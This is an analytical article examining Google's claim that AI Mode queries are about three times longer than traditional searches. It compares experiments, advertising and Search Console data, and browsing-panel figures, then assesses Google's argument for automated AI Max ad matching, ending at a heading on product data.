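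AI Mode queries can average three times the length of traditional searches without anyone changing how they write, if people take their longer questions to AI Mode. Suppose a person has always typed both "garden centre hours" and "can I repot an orchid while it is flowering" into traditional search. If they move the second question to AI Mode, their queries average nine words there and three in traditional search.

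Most people probably do some of both, and the two effects multiply:

length ratio = phrasing factor × sorting factor

The phrasing factor is the average length of AI Mode queries divided by the average length people would have used for the same needs in traditional search. The sorting factor is that hypothetical length divided by the average length of actual traditional queries. The phrasing and sorting factors are 3 and 1 in the yellow leaves example and 1 and 3 in the repotting example, but 1.5 and 2 would also multiply to three. Google's logs can't easily separate the factors because they contain only the query a person sent, not the one they would have typed into the other tool.

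Some requests have almost no equivalent in traditional search. London Business School's *How Gen AI is changing online consumer behaviour* compares using a chatbot to asking a friend, with the example of someone who wants to sunbathe in the morning, see some culture in the afternoon and eat well at night. A traditional searcher would probably have started with something like "sunny city breaks" and read the results to work out the rest.

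Speech alone can't explain much of the gap. Voice, images and video together made up roughly a sixth of AI Mode queries in May, so at most about a sixth were spoken. If the typed queries were no longer than traditional ones, at three words, the spoken ones would have to average 39 words to bring the overall average to nine. People can also speak to ordinary Google Search, which would lengthen those queries too and narrow the gap.

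Programs could raise or lower the ratio. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examines the searches that AI assistants run while answering people's questions. It reports that almost all of these searches had fewer than 10 to 15 terms, but were still substantially longer than the two to four terms typical of people. If such searches reach Google's ordinary results, they lengthen traditional queries and lower the ratio. They would raise it only if programs sent them to AI Mode itself. Automated queries can also be short. In 1998 AltaVista received the one-word query "applet" more than a million times, and Silverstein and colleagues traced nearly all the queries containing that word to a robot.

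A more plausible explanation is that people are bringing questions back to Google from chatbots. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* suggests that Google lost questions to chatbots and has since been winning some back by answering long questions directly. Chatbot prompts are long enough to raise the average query length noticeably. Nearly 80% of the user prompts in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* had more than 20 terms. If 27% of AI Mode queries were 25-word prompts and the rest were ordinary three-word searches, the average would be about nine words. But showing that people had brought these questions back from a chatbot would require tracking the same people's use of both Google and chatbots.

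### What left ordinary search when people took up chatbots

Padilla and colleagues come closest to observing how people sort their questions. From a panel of more than a million people, they picked 2,041 who began using ChatGPT, Bing Chat or Google's Bard between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted someone as an adopter if they visited a chatbot at least once a week for three consecutive weeks. They compared the change in each group's searches with the change among people who had not yet adopted a chatbot but later did. This removes seasonal swings that affect everybody and avoids comparing chatbot users with people who never became interested.

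Searching jumped in the first three weeks, probably because adopters were required to be active online, then barely changed until about week 20, when it began to fall. The table shows the average change from week 20 onwards. The row for three to five words is the total minus the short and long searches.

| Type of search | Weekly number before adoption | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|
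| All | 32.7 | −7.1 | −21.7% |
| With a question word | 3.8 | −1.3 | −33% |
| Two words or fewer | 5.0 | −1.5 | −29% |
| Three to five words | 21.0 | −3.1 | −15% |
| Six words or more | 6.6 | −2.5 | −37% |
| Name of a website only | 0.8 | −0.2 | −30% (not statistically significant) |

The researchers interpret the delay as the time people took to learn what chatbots were good for. Searches with words such as "how" and "why" fell sharply, which supports sorting, because people seem to have stopped putting many of their questions to a search engine. The researchers also say that navigational searches, such as typing "reddit" to reach Reddit, did not decline. That is plausible, since most chatbots at the time didn't link to websites, but the evidence is weak. The estimate is a 30% fall, and there were so few of these searches that the true change could easily be zero or an even larger fall.

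Long searches fell most, as the sorting explanation predicts, but short ones fell nearly as much, which limits the ratio this kind of sorting could produce. If the short, middle and long searches averaged two, four and eight words, the searches that disappeared would have averaged about 5.0 words and those that remained about 4.4, a ratio of 1.1. If the long searches averaged twelve words, the ratio would still be only about 1.3. These figures are rough because they rest on uncertain estimates, but they are far below three. Moving existing searches to an AI tool would not have been enough to reach that ratio in 2023. People would also have had to reword the searches they moved, or bring requests that they had never typed into a search engine.

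The study can't show which of these happened, because the browsing records contain the text of searches but not of chatbot prompts. It also covers only desktop computers, not phones, where people may well speak their queries more often. Its age is a bigger limitation, because nearly all the chatbots in the data answered only from fixed training data and were useless for finding today's football scores or a nearby plumber. AI Mode searches the web, gives links and is part of Google, so people can use it for a much wider range of questions, including short ones.

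People may not take their hardest questions to the AI. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler, 2025) describes a study in which 22 people were given four health questions and a screen with a web search engine on one side and a chatbot on the other. On the two questions where people felt least sure of the answer beforehand, they relied on the chatbot alone in 5% and 14% of cases, and usually used both tools. On the other two, about dental sealants and melatonin for jet lag, they used only the chatbot in 32% and 27% of cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that people won't necessarily leave a hard question to a chatbot. A question that takes many words to ask may also be easy to answer.

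### Experiments that hold the task fixed

Researchers can measure how the tool affects phrasing by giving everyone the same task and randomly assigning each person a tool. Participants then can't choose which tool to use for which question, and the two groups should be similar on average.

In 2023, Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft Research compared a search engine with an AI tool in a study of 90 Americans recruited online. Each person looked at five pairs of SUVs and chose the one in each pair with more cargo space for its length. One group used a search engine that returned links, and the other used a tool built on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, that answered in prose. The search group made an average of 2.5 queries per pair, and the AI group made 1.9. The researchers did not report words per query, but they scored each query by how many things it asked about, counting up to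 two cars, two measurements and one calculation. The average score was 1.8 for the search engine and 3.4 for the AI tool.

People put more of the problem into each query. The paper contrasts simple searches such as "jeep wrangler length" with an 18-word question that asks which of two cars has the better ratio of cargo space to length. Looking up the cargo space and length of both cars with simple searches in the same style would take four queries totaling 18 words. The single question is four times as long as the average of those queries, but it takes no more typing than all four together.

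The experiment may also exaggerate how much people write by themselves, because many participants in the AI group pasted the instructions into the tool. Outside a laboratory, people seldom have a written description of what they want to know. *Evolving Paradigms in Task-Based Search and Learning* (Guan and Wang, 2025) reports the same behavior in a study of five students who used both Bing and Microsoft's Copilot. The students generally wrote shorter queries in Bing while exploring a topic, but two of them began with Copilot by pasting in the entire task.

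Wazzan and colleagues avoided this problem by using pictures. They assigned 60 people on a university campus at random to Bing or Bing Chat and showed them six street scenes. For each scene, participants had two minutes to work out where in the world it was. They had to put what they saw into their own words, so there was no question to copy. After the researchers left out five people who never used their search tool, the results were:

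| | Bing | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 29 | 26 |
| Average terms per query | 4.19 | 6.06 |
| Average queries per scene | 1.98 | 1.04 |
| Queries phrased as questions | 17% | 73% |

The comparison between Bing and Bing Chat is good evidence that the tool changes how people phrase their queries. Overall, queries to Bing Chat were 1.45 times as long as queries to Bing. Opening queries were about twice as long, with about six terms in Bing Chat and three in Bing. The gap then narrowed because Bing users added terms as they went along, while Bing Chat users stayed at about six.

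If the same factors held for Google, sorting and the other explanations would have to account for a further factor of 1.5 to 2.1 to reach three. They may well not hold, because guessing a location against the clock is very different from planning a holiday, and people have had several years since then to get used to chatbots. The phrasing factor for AI Mode today could well be larger.

Multiplying terms per query by queries per scene gives about 8.3 terms per scene for Bing and 6.3 for Bing Chat, so the Bing Chat group wrote less in total despite its longer queries. The time limit probably contributed, since a chatbot's answer takes longer to appear and to read. The Bing Chat group also scored lower, averaging 2,725 points out of 5,000 against 3,189 for the Bing group.

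Later experiments don't always find that an AI tool reduces the number of queries. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 194 people to a chatbot or a search engine and asked them to read up on a debated topic, such as school uniforms. The chatbot group sent more prompts (3.11 on average) than the search group sent queries. The search group made 4.23 queries and clicks combined. People exploring a subject, rather than looking for one answer, seem to ask a chatbot more questions than they ask a search engine. The paper does not report the length of the prompts or queries.

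Newer word counts that compare the two tools directly are hard to find. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) lists the number of words typed among its planned measures, but its experiment on choosing live events compares a chat tool with a set of filters, not with keyword search.

The task can change query length as much as the tool does. In *Data Discovery using LLMs* (2025), the same 32 people used the same AI tool to look for datasets in two different tasks. Their queries averaged 21.8 words when they searched freely and 33.5 words when they followed a guided task. The ratio of 1.54 is slightly larger than the one between Bing Chat and Bing. If people use AI Mode for different tasks than traditional search, that could therefore explain a good part of Google's ratio.

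### Google's explanation

Google's own explanation, in its May report, is that using Search once meant "translating those questions into keywords" and that people have now stopped worrying about the "right way" to ask. In its strongest form, the argument is that people already had the longer question in mind. The person with the orchid always wanted to know why its leaves were turning yellow, but typed three keywords because a search engine could use nothing else. Without that restriction, people write questions as long as the ones they would ask another person. This would apply to all users and to both easy and hard questions, so it would also help explain why the ratio stayed near three while AI Mode gained so many users.

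The history of search and the rise from 17% to 73% in the share of queries phrased as questions both support this argument. But in the best experiment, phrasing made queries between 1.5 and two times longer, not three, and people don't always stop using keywords when AI becomes available. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues, 2026) studied a technology company that introduced an AI-assisted search tool for questions about pay, leave and other personnel matters while keeping its old one. In search logs from six countries, queries to the new tool were hardly longer than those to the old one, and one or two words remained the norm in both.

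That comparison was not randomised, and the logs for the new tool covered only two weeks. The tool showed an AI answer for 343 of 1,226 logged queries, so it was more like a results page with occasional AI Overviews than like AI Mode. People may write full questions only when a tool looks like something they can talk to. If so, AI Overviews alone would lengthen queries less than AI Mode does.

Google's report also contains evidence for sorting. Google writes that AI is changing "what people search for" as well as how they search, and lists creative work first among the most popular topics in AI Mode. Over six months, queries about planning grew 80% faster than AI Mode queries as a whole. One sample request is for five sarcastic but sweet sticky notes to invite a partner on a date. People had little reason to type that into a traditional search engine, which could not have written the notes.

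Google is better placed than any university to separate the two effects. It could make AI Mode more prominent for a random group of users and compare the length of all their searches, in both products, with that of everyone else's. Technology companies routinely run such experiments, but Google has not published results from one on query length.

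## What data from outside Google show

Outsiders can't see Google's logs, so they rely on three partial records of searches. Advertisers have the search terms report, which lists queries on which their ads appeared. Website owners have Search Console, a Google tool that lists queries for which Google showed a link to their site and counts each showing as an impression. Research companies have browsing panels, groups of people who let software record the pages they visit.

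Google does not mark AI Mode queries in the search terms report or in Search Console. Search Console began to separate out clicks from AI features on 1 December, with groups of AI queries to follow, according to *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). But a single report covers both AI Overviews and AI Mode (Wilson-Beales, 2026, *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*), and groups of similar queries are unlikely to show how long each query was.

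Panel data can distinguish AI Mode searches from traditional ones. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reported that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of October's searches in data from Similarweb, a web analytics company. If AI Mode queries are three times as long as traditional ones, the overall average at that share is 13.6% above the traditional average, or about 3.4 words instead of three. Outside data that show no tripling in the overall average are therefore compatible with Google's comparison between its two products, but they count against the podcast wording, "has increased 3x", if it refers to searches in general.

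### How Google filters the search terms report

The search terms report leaves out queries that too few people make. Seer Interactive (2020) quoted Google's support page when the rule took effect in September 2020. The report "only includes terms that a significant number of users searched for", even if somebody clicked on the ad. In July 2025 Marvin, the podcast's host, explained that the threshold applies to every query and depends on how often people make it across all of Google, in comments reprinted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Defends Hidden Search Terms As Solely Privacy Driven* (2025). An advertiser can therefore see a common query that produced one impression but may not see a rare one that cost it $100. Marvin said the purpose was privacy and gave no number for the threshold.

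Long queries are much more likely to fall below it, because there are so many ways to word them. Suppose a million people are looking for similar shoes, and each word in a query could be any of five equally likely choices:

- Three-word queries have 5³ = 125 possible versions, so about 8,000 people type each one.
- Nine-word queries have 5⁹ ≈ 1.95 million possible versions, which is more than the number of people searching.

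A threshold of 50 people would keep all the short queries and remove nearly all the long ones. Real wording is less evenly spread, and some full questions are very common, but each added word still multiplies the number of possible versions.

The visible queries are probably unrepresentative in other ways too. Collin Slattery, who runs an advertising agency, compared visible and hidden queries across 933 campaigns and nearly 14 million clicks. According to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads hidden search terms cost advertisers*, people clicked on ads 44% less often when the query was hidden. Marvin replied that Slattery had found little difference outside brand-name campaigns. Slattery's comparison covered cost and clicks, not query length, but it is a reason for caution about any average based only on visible queries.

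In May 2026 advertisers noticed that Google had added a passage to a help page about which ad group takes priority when several could match a search. For searches involving AI Mode, AI Overviews, Lens or autocomplete, the term in an advertiser's search terms report may be "the best approximation of the user's intent", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Search Terms Report Shows Best Approximation Of User's Intent* (2026). For example, if someone asks AI Mode for a quiet dishwasher that fits a narrow gap in a rented flat, the advertiser might see "slimline quiet dishwasher".

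Search Engine Journal's *Google Quietly Alters Search Terms Reporting For AI Queries In Google Ads* pointed out that Google has not said how close the approximations are to the original wording or whether advertisers can tell them from real queries. Google has not said that the approximations are shorter either, but they probably are in most cases, because a term that stands for many differently worded questions has to leave out the details that distinguish them. Lens searches that use a photograph and no words are an exception, since they can appear as a few words of text.

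The order in which Google applies the two filters may also affect the report. If Google turns a thousand different questions into one common term before it applies the threshold, they can appear in the report as if a thousand people had typed the same short query. If it applies the threshold first, most of them disappear. Google has not explained the order, but the long wording is missing from the report either way.

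### Tabeling's two analyses of Google Ads data

Jason Tabeling, an executive at the consultancy Further, examined whether queries were getting longer before AI Mode existed. Search Engine Land's *How search query length is shifting in the LLM era* describes his analysis of 41 million queries from January 2022 to May 2024, which he divided into three periods: before ChatGPT, the 13 months after its launch, and the first five months of 2024.

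Query length rose slowly. The share of queries with seven or eight words nearly doubled after ChatGPT arrived, mostly because the share with five or six words fell. Other lengths changed much less. By the end of the period studied, about 10% of queries had more than seven words, and most still had fewer than four.

The data contained 83 million impressions, only about two per query. If Tabeling counted every query once, as the wording suggests, a question that appeared once would have the same weight as a two-word query that appeared 10,000 times. That would make long queries look more common than they are in everyday searching.

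Tabeling's second analysis, also for Search Engine Land, uses impressions instead and reports a far bigger change. The table gives the shares at the start and end of the period. The last row is 100% minus the published shares.

| Words in query | Share of impressions at start | Share at end | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two | 42% | 24% | −18 |
| Three or four | 33% | 48% | +15 |
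| Five or more | 25% | 28% | +3 |

Tabeling interprets this as a move to natural language, but most of the growth was in queries of three or four words. Someone who types "trail running shoes" instead of "running shoes" is being more specific but no more conversational. If the three groups averaged 1.5, 3.5 and 7 words, the overall average rose from about 3.5 to 4.0 words, or 13%, which is far less than a tripling but still worth an advertiser's attention.

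The article's dates are doubtful. It says the data run from January 2025 to August 2026, but a copy saved in July 2026 already had that end date. It also says the first analysis appeared "a year ago", and that analysis used data ending in May 2024. The article was most likely written in 2025 and given a later year in an update. If so, the 18-point fall took place within a few months, when AI Mode was too new to have caused it. PPC Land (2026) reported that AI Mode accounted for 0.01% of American desktop activity in May 2025, based on data from the panel company Datos.

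AI Mode alone could not have caused such a fall, even if the stated dates are right. At 6.8% of searches, and even with no short queries among them, it would have lowered the share of one- and two-word queries from 42% to about 39%. The rest must have come from changes in ordinary searches or in the advertising accounts. The queries in an account's report get longer when the advertiser chooses longer keywords or switches on a setting such as AI Max, which lets Google match ads to queries beyond those keywords. Tabeling does not say how many accounts or queries the second analysis covered, so one or two big advertisers might account for much of the change.

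The figures for conversions, meaning sales or other results that advertisers want, contradict each other. The article says that the share from one- and two-word queries fell from 62% to 52%, then gives the fall as 35 points. The other groups support the larger number:

- Three or four words: 20% to 46%, a gain of 26 points
- Five or six words: 3% to 9%, a gain of 6 points
- Seven or more words: 1% to 4%, a gain of 3 points

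Those gains total 35 points, which implies that the share from one- and two-word queries fell from 76% to 41%. That can't be the same measurement as the fall from 62% to 52%. One pair of figures may cover a quarter and the other a month, but the article doesn't explain the difference. The impression shares come from the same data but don't contradict each other.

### No clear shift in 400 accounts

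By contrast, Kerhoas found no clear shift to longer reported queries in an analysis of more than 400 Google Ads accounts, published on 9 November. Kerhoas concluded that the search terms report is missing AI searches.

A small example shows how both this and Google's "3x" can be true. Suppose that 1,000 queries consist of 932 traditional searches of three words and 68 AI Mode queries of nine words. The true average is 3.41 words, almost 14% more than for traditional searches alone. Suppose also that Google hides 48 of the AI Mode queries because they are too rare and replaces the other 20 with approximations of four words. The 952 queries left in the report average 3.02 words, an increase of less than 1%, which is too small to count as a clear shift.

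The numbers for hidden and approximated queries are invented, and the example makes the favorable assumption that every traditional query passes the threshold. But the same flat result would appear if people hardly used AI Mode, or if AI Mode queries were no longer than others, so Kerhoas's finding is better evidence about the report than about how people search.

The filters do less to explain why Kerhoas and Tabeling disagree. Both used queries that Google chose to report, and the growth Tabeling found was in queries of three and four words, which are often common enough to pass the threshold. If short queries had lost 18 points of share across Google Ads, the drop should have been obvious in Kerhoas's 400 accounts. Tabeling's accounts were probably unusual, or their settings changed. Kerhoas's result is the safer guide to what a typical advertiser will see, because no single advertiser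 can easily dominate a count of 400 accounts.

The British marketing agency Adido compared impressions by query length in 2025 and 2026 and also found little change. Phrases of two or three words had the largest share in both years. Adido added that some impressions may not come from people, a problem that is easier to examine in Search Console.

### Replies to an AI in Search Console

Search Console also lists AI Mode follow-ups as separate queries. Most look like ordinary searches, but a few make sense only in a conversation. Jan-Willem Bobbink looked for these conversational queries in the records of 155 sites from June 2025 to September 2026. His study, GSC Wizard's *AI Mode Queries in Search Console*, appeared in October on the website of a company that sells software for analysing Search Console data, and it uses that software's categories.

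Bobbink calls three of the categories "AI-shaped". The others contain unusual queries that are not good evidence of a conversation. The last column is an inference from the typical length of each kind of query.

| Category | Example or description | AI-shaped? | Likely effect on average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply artefact | "yes please" | Yes | Lowers it |
| Pivot follow-up | "what about salary" | Yes | Little |
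| Conversational question | "is it good" | Yes | Little |
| Tracker probe | Test prompt from a tool that monitors AI answers | No | Raises it |
| Agent harness | Whole instruction to a machine, logged as one query | No | Raises it a lot |
| Pasted string | Error message or copied text | No | Usually raises it |
| Search operator | Query with a special search command | No | Little |
| Long uncategorised query | Ten or more words with no clearer marker | No | Raises it |

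Bare replies rose about 21-fold, from 5.6 to 116 per million impressions, and appeared on 94 of the sites. Their rate peaked at 130 to 138 in April and early May 2026, halved by late June and then recovered to about 120. Pivot follow-ups grew 39-fold but reached only 4.6 per million.

The replies are convincing evidence that people are talking to Google. Almost nobody has a reason to type "yes please" into an ordinary search box. The replies also reflect the habits of different languages, and three quarters of German yes-replies include a word such as "bitte" (please). Bobbink warns that "ja" or "si" alone can be part of a brand name or an abbreviation, but that would not explain a 21-fold rise.

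AI-shaped queries made up 0.13% of impressions, or 1,300 per million. Even at September's rates, bare replies and pivot follow-ups account for about 120 of those. The rest must be conversational questions such as "is it good", which people could have typed before AI Mode existed. The AI-shaped share rose from 0.032% to 0.22% on the median site, but it fell when Bobbink pooled all impressions, because a few very large sites dominate the total. People clicked on 35.6% of the pooled impressions, a very high rate that suggests many of them came from people looking for a well-known site by name.

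The 0.13% is not an estimate of AI Mode's share of searches. A clear twenty-word question about repotting an orchid would be counted among the long uncategorised queries, even though Google says people ask AI Mode questions like that. Google also withholds very rare queries from Search Console for privacy. Thousands of people type "yes please", so that reply appears in the data, while the long question that began the conversation may be unique and therefore withheld. As a result, the part of an AI Mode conversation that outsiders can recognise most easily is often the shortest.

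The replies make up only 116 per million impressions, too few to noticeably affect the average query length. If these one- or two-word replies replaced three- or four-word searches, the average would fall by less than a thousandth of a word. Automated prompts can have a much larger effect, since one 300-word prompt in every thousand queries would raise a mean of 3.5 words to 3.8. Studies of query length in Search Console should remove automated prompts first or report the full distribution of lengths.

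### What browsing panels show

Panels record searches on the user's side, so Google's filters don't affect their data. Datos follows tens of millions of desktop users in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. In Datos's figures for the first quarter of 2026, reported by PPC Land, five-word queries made up 9.2% to 9.5% of searches in the United States, six-word queries 6.3%, seven-word queries 4.4% and queries of 15 words or more 1.7%. Europeans wrote slightly shorter queries. Five-word queries made up 7.7% to 8.0% of their searches, and six-word queries up to 4.8%.

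The share of American searches falls by about 30% with each added word. If that continues up to 14 words, roughly 31% of searches have five words or more. For the overall average to reach nine words, those longer searches would need to average at least 20 words, which is impossible when so many of them have five, six or seven. The true average is probably between four and five. So the average length of all searches on American desktops has not come close to tripling from three words.

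Queries have lengthened somewhat. In the last quarter of 2025, those with six to nine words were growing fastest in the United States, and they kept growing in early 2026. Shares must add up to 100%, so if some lengths gained, others lost. The stable share of five-word queries is therefore not evidence for PPC Land's view that longer queries are "additive rather than replacing shorter ones". Short searches may simply have become less frequent. Rand Fishkin, who works with Datos on the reports, noted that Google searches per American searcher fell by nearly 20% during 2025. If someone who made 100 searches a month gives up 20 short ones, their 20 long searches go from 20% of the total to 25%.

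The data on very long queries are harder to interpret. PPC Land's article on the previous quarter reported that queries of 15 or more words had about the same volume as seven-word queries. By March they had less than half the volume, yet PPC Land said they had rebounded. Their volume fluctuates a lot, but a fall that large followed by a recovery would be surprising. A change in method or a loose description is at least as likely an explanation.

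Desktop data also leave out phones, which Fishkin estimates account for two thirds of searches. People often speak to their phones, which could make mobile queries longer, but typing on a small screen could make them shorter.

Datos found much less use of AI Mode than Similarweb did. In the second quarter of 2026, AI Mode accounted for 0.13% of American desktop visits and 0.29% of European ones, according to Search Engine Journal. Traditional search makes up about 10% of desktop activity, so the American figure is equivalent to a little over 1% of search activity, compared with Similarweb's 6.8% of searches in October. Growth over the summer may explain some of the gap. Counting visits instead of prompts would also lower AI Mode's share, because one visit can include many prompts. Goodwin reported that prompts per session had more than doubled since January.

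If AI Mode accounts for about 1.3% of searches and its queries are three times as long, the overall average length would rise by 2.6%, compared with 13.6% at Similarweb's share. RealityMine, another panel company, found in *AI-powered search* that the average American search on Google grew from 24 to 26 characters in a year, an increase of 8%, which lies between those two figures. A tripling would have taken it to 72 characters. The share of searches with more than 30 characters also rose by 17%, so the change was not confined to a few extreme queries.

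This is the most direct outside check on the claim that query length "has increased 3x", because it compares the same kind of average at two dates. RealityMine's British numbers are less reliable than its American ones, which agree with each other. RealityMine reports the same 8% rise for the United Kingdom, but also a change from 21 to 26 characters, which is a 24% rise. Even 24% is far below the 200% increase that a tripling requires.

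### Longer queries bring up more AI Overviews

Google's choice of which queries get AI Overviews can also make AI search queries look longer. In November 2025 Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, published an analysis of 146 million results pages. AI Overviews appeared on about a fifth of them, and were much more common for long queries.

| Words in query | Share of all results pages | Pages with an AI Overview |
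|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 9.9% |
| 3 | 28.0% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 27.6% |
| 6 | 7.4% | 36.6% |
| 7 or more | 8.4% | 46.4% |

Queries that brought up an AI Overview averaged 4.8 words and the others 3.6, counting the last group as eight words. The AI Overview queries were 1.3 times as long, although nobody in this comparison changed how they search. Google tends to answer long queries with AI, so counting those queries as AI search would produce a difference in length before anyone had adapted to the feature.

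This can't explain Google's "3x" figure, which is for AI Mode, where people choose to ask the AI. But it is a reason not to apply the figure to AI search in general, as readers might when they see the phrase "AI search queries".

Both Ahrefs and Peec AI found that AI Overviews appear more often as queries get longer, from two words upwards, but the proportion of searches with them is less certain. Peec AI, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers, tested 500,000 prompts in April 2026 and found AI Overviews on 64.6% of two-word queries and 89.1% of those with 11 to 15 words. Google may have expanded the feature since Ahrefs collected its data, but Peec AI's prompts are also unlikely to resemble ordinary searches. For example, very few of them can have been for a website by name.

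### The evidence side by side

Several of these measurements concern different things, so the table gives the population and measure for each.

| Source | Population | Measure | Result | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabeling's first analysis, Search Engine Land | 41 million Google Ads queries, January 2022 to May 2024 | Queries by word count | Slow rise; about 10% had more than seven words | Omits rare queries and predates AI Mode |
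| Tabeling's second analysis, Search Engine Land | Google Ads queries from January 2025; end date doubtful | Share of impressions by word count | One or two words fell from 42% to 24%; three or four rose from 33% to 48% | Unknown number of accounts and possible changes in their settings |
| Kerhoas | More than 400 Google Ads accounts | Length of reported queries | No clear shift | Omits rare queries and may replace AI queries with approximations |
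| Bobbink, GSC Wizard | 155 sites, June 2025 to September 2026 | Queries that resemble conversation | Bare replies rose from 5.6 to 116 per million impressions; all AI-shaped queries were 0.13% | Cannot recognise long AI Mode questions |
| Datos, reported by PPC Land | Desktop users in the US, EU and UK, early 2026 | Share of searches by word count | In the US, 6.3% had six words, 4.4% seven and 1.7% at least 15 | No phones |
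| RealityMine | Panels in the US and UK, 2025 to 2026 | Average characters per search | US average rose from 24 to 26 | Does not separate AI Mode; UK figures conflict |
| Similarweb, reported by Goodwin | Similarweb's search data, October 2026 | AI Mode's share of searches | 6.8% | Gives no query length |
| Ahrefs | 146 million results pages, 2025 | Share with an AI Overview, by query length | 9.5% at one word, 46.4% at seven or more | Counts pages, not searches, and excludes AI Mode |

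## What advertisers are asked to conclude, and whether it follows

Google wants advertisers to leave more of the matching between ads and searches to its software. It makes the case in pieces, across the October podcast, its pages about AI Max and its remarks to investors. In full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Customers now ask Google long questions and search with photos and voice.
2. No advertiser can list all of those questions as keywords in advance.
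3. Google's software can find a suitable ad from the question and from the AI answer to it.
4. The people who ask these questions are worth paying to reach.
5. Advertisers should therefore let Google do the matching and give it fuller data about their products.

Google's account of how the matching works is credible, and its advice about product data is sound for most shops. Its claim that these queries are worth buying is weaker, because Google has published very little that would let an advertiser check it.

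### How an ad reaches an AI answer

A shop that sells strollers might have a single keyword, "travel stroller". By choosing a match type, the shop tells Google how far a query may differ from the keyword and still match it.

| Setting | Queries that the ad can appear on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Those that mean the same as the keyword | "stroller for travel" |
| Phrase match | Those that include the keyword's meaning | "best travel stroller under $200" |
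| Broad match | Those related to the keyword, even if they share no words with it | "pushchair that fits in an overhead bin" |
| AI Max | All of the above, plus queries that fit the shop's web pages or ads | "baby carrier for hot weather", if the shop has a page about carriers |

Now a parent asks AI Mode, "What do we need for getting around Rome with a one-year-old?" Exact and phrase match both fail because the question doesn't mention a stroller. Broad match might work, since a family with a small child could well want one, but the connection is loose.

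Google says AI Max finds extra queries with broad match and "keywordless technology", and learns from an advertiser's existing keywords, ads and web addresses. If the shop has a page about strollers for city holidays, that page fits the parent's question much better than the keyword does. AI Max can also rewrite the ad's headline and send the parent straight to that page.

The AI answer then adds details the parent never typed. It might warn that the old centre is full of cobblestones and suggest a light stroller with good suspension. According to Rijo, Marvin said at the end of the podcast that Google matches ads in AI search to "both the query and the content of the AI response". The stroller ad fits that answer much more closely than it fits the parent's question.

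When Google (2025) announced its first tests of ads in AI Mode, it said the ads might appear below the response or inside it. Its example was someone who asks how to build a website for a small business with limited resources and sees an ad for a website builder. That question already mentions building a website, so broad match could have found the advertiser without using the answer. The Rome question better illustrates what the answer contributes.

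It also shows that this kind of matching hardly depends on long queries. A parent who types only "Rome with toddler" might get much the same answer, with the same suggestion and ad. If the answer supplies the detail, Google's case for automated matching would hold even if "3x" were wrong. But the shop would then be paying to appear beside text that Google's model had just written, which no advertiser can read in advance or turn into a keyword list.

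### Which campaigns can appear there

Google's 2025 announcement listed the campaigns that can place ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode:

- Performance Max, in which the advertiser supplies text, images and a goal, and Google decides where to show the ads across its products
- Shopping campaigns, which show individual products with a picture and a price
- Search campaigns that use broad match, with or without AI Max

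Search campaigns with only exact or phrase keywords are not on the list of those that can show ads in AI answers. Under those rules, if a parent typed "travel stroller" into AI Mode, a shop's exact match keyword "travel stroller" would not get its ad into the answer. Advertisers who want to appear there must loosen their matching because Google requires it, whatever their customers type and however long their queries are.

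PPC Land's *Independent tests show AI Max underperforms traditional match types* points out that broad match keywords qualify for AI Mode without AI Max, even though Google markets AI Max as the way in.

Since September 2026, some advertisers have had AI Max without choosing it. According to Google's *About reporting in AI Max for Search campaigns*, Google automatically upgrades campaigns to AI Max if they use any of three older features: Dynamic Search Ads, which match queries to an advertiser's web pages instead of to keywords; automatically created assets, which are headlines and descriptions that Google writes; and the campaign-level broad match setting, which makes every keyword in a campaign broad match.

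Each of these features did part of what AI Max does, so the advertisers affected had already accepted some automation. But AI Max is now opt-out for them rather than opt-in. The upgrades also make adoption a weaker sign of satisfaction. In autumn 2025 Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors that hundreds of thousands of advertisers used AI Max. A similar count today would include advertisers who were upgraded without asking for it.

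### Whether keyword lists still work

The figures for length and multimodal searches describe AI Mode, which accounted for about one in fifteen searches in Similarweb's October data. Most of the remaining searches are the sort that keyword lists have always had to match. Google could fairly reply that AI Mode is growing fast and that advertisers should prepare for next year's searches. That is a good reason to start testing now, but a weak one for rebuilding a whole account.

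Advertisers also had a way to handle unforeseen wording long before AI Mode. Broad match exists so that they don't have to guess every phrase a customer might use. "What can I push a toddler in that folds up for a plane?" shares no words with "travel stroller", but broad match can connect them. The difficulty of listing long questions is therefore much less of a problem for advertisers who already use broad match than for those who rely on exact and phrase match.

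Google's own figures suggest the same. Its launch post for AI Max put the typical gain in conversions at 14%, and at 27% for campaigns that mostly used exact and phrase keywords. If 14% is an average over all campaigns, those that already relied on broad match must have gained less than that.

Google says keywordless matching finds customers whom no keyword would reach. Advertisers can partly check this in Google's keywords report, which has two total rows for AI Max. One counts traffic from broad match versions of the advertiser's own keywords, which ordinary broad match could have brought in anyway. The other counts traffic matched through the advertiser's web pages or ads instead of keywords, and only this row measures something that broad match can't do.

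The second kind can be large. In 2025 Ezra Sackett of the agency Monks examined about 30,000 search terms from AI Max and found that fewer than half showed a keyword match. PPC Land also reports that 99% of impressions in this test produced no conversions, which is close to normal for search ads. If 5% of people click on an ad and 5% of those buy something, 99.75% of impressions lead to no sale.

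Photographs are the best evidence for Google's argument. If someone photographs a stroller and types nothing, no keyword can match until Google's software identifies what is in the picture. Spoken questions are weaker evidence, because keywords can match the transcript just as they match typed words.

### Fuller product data

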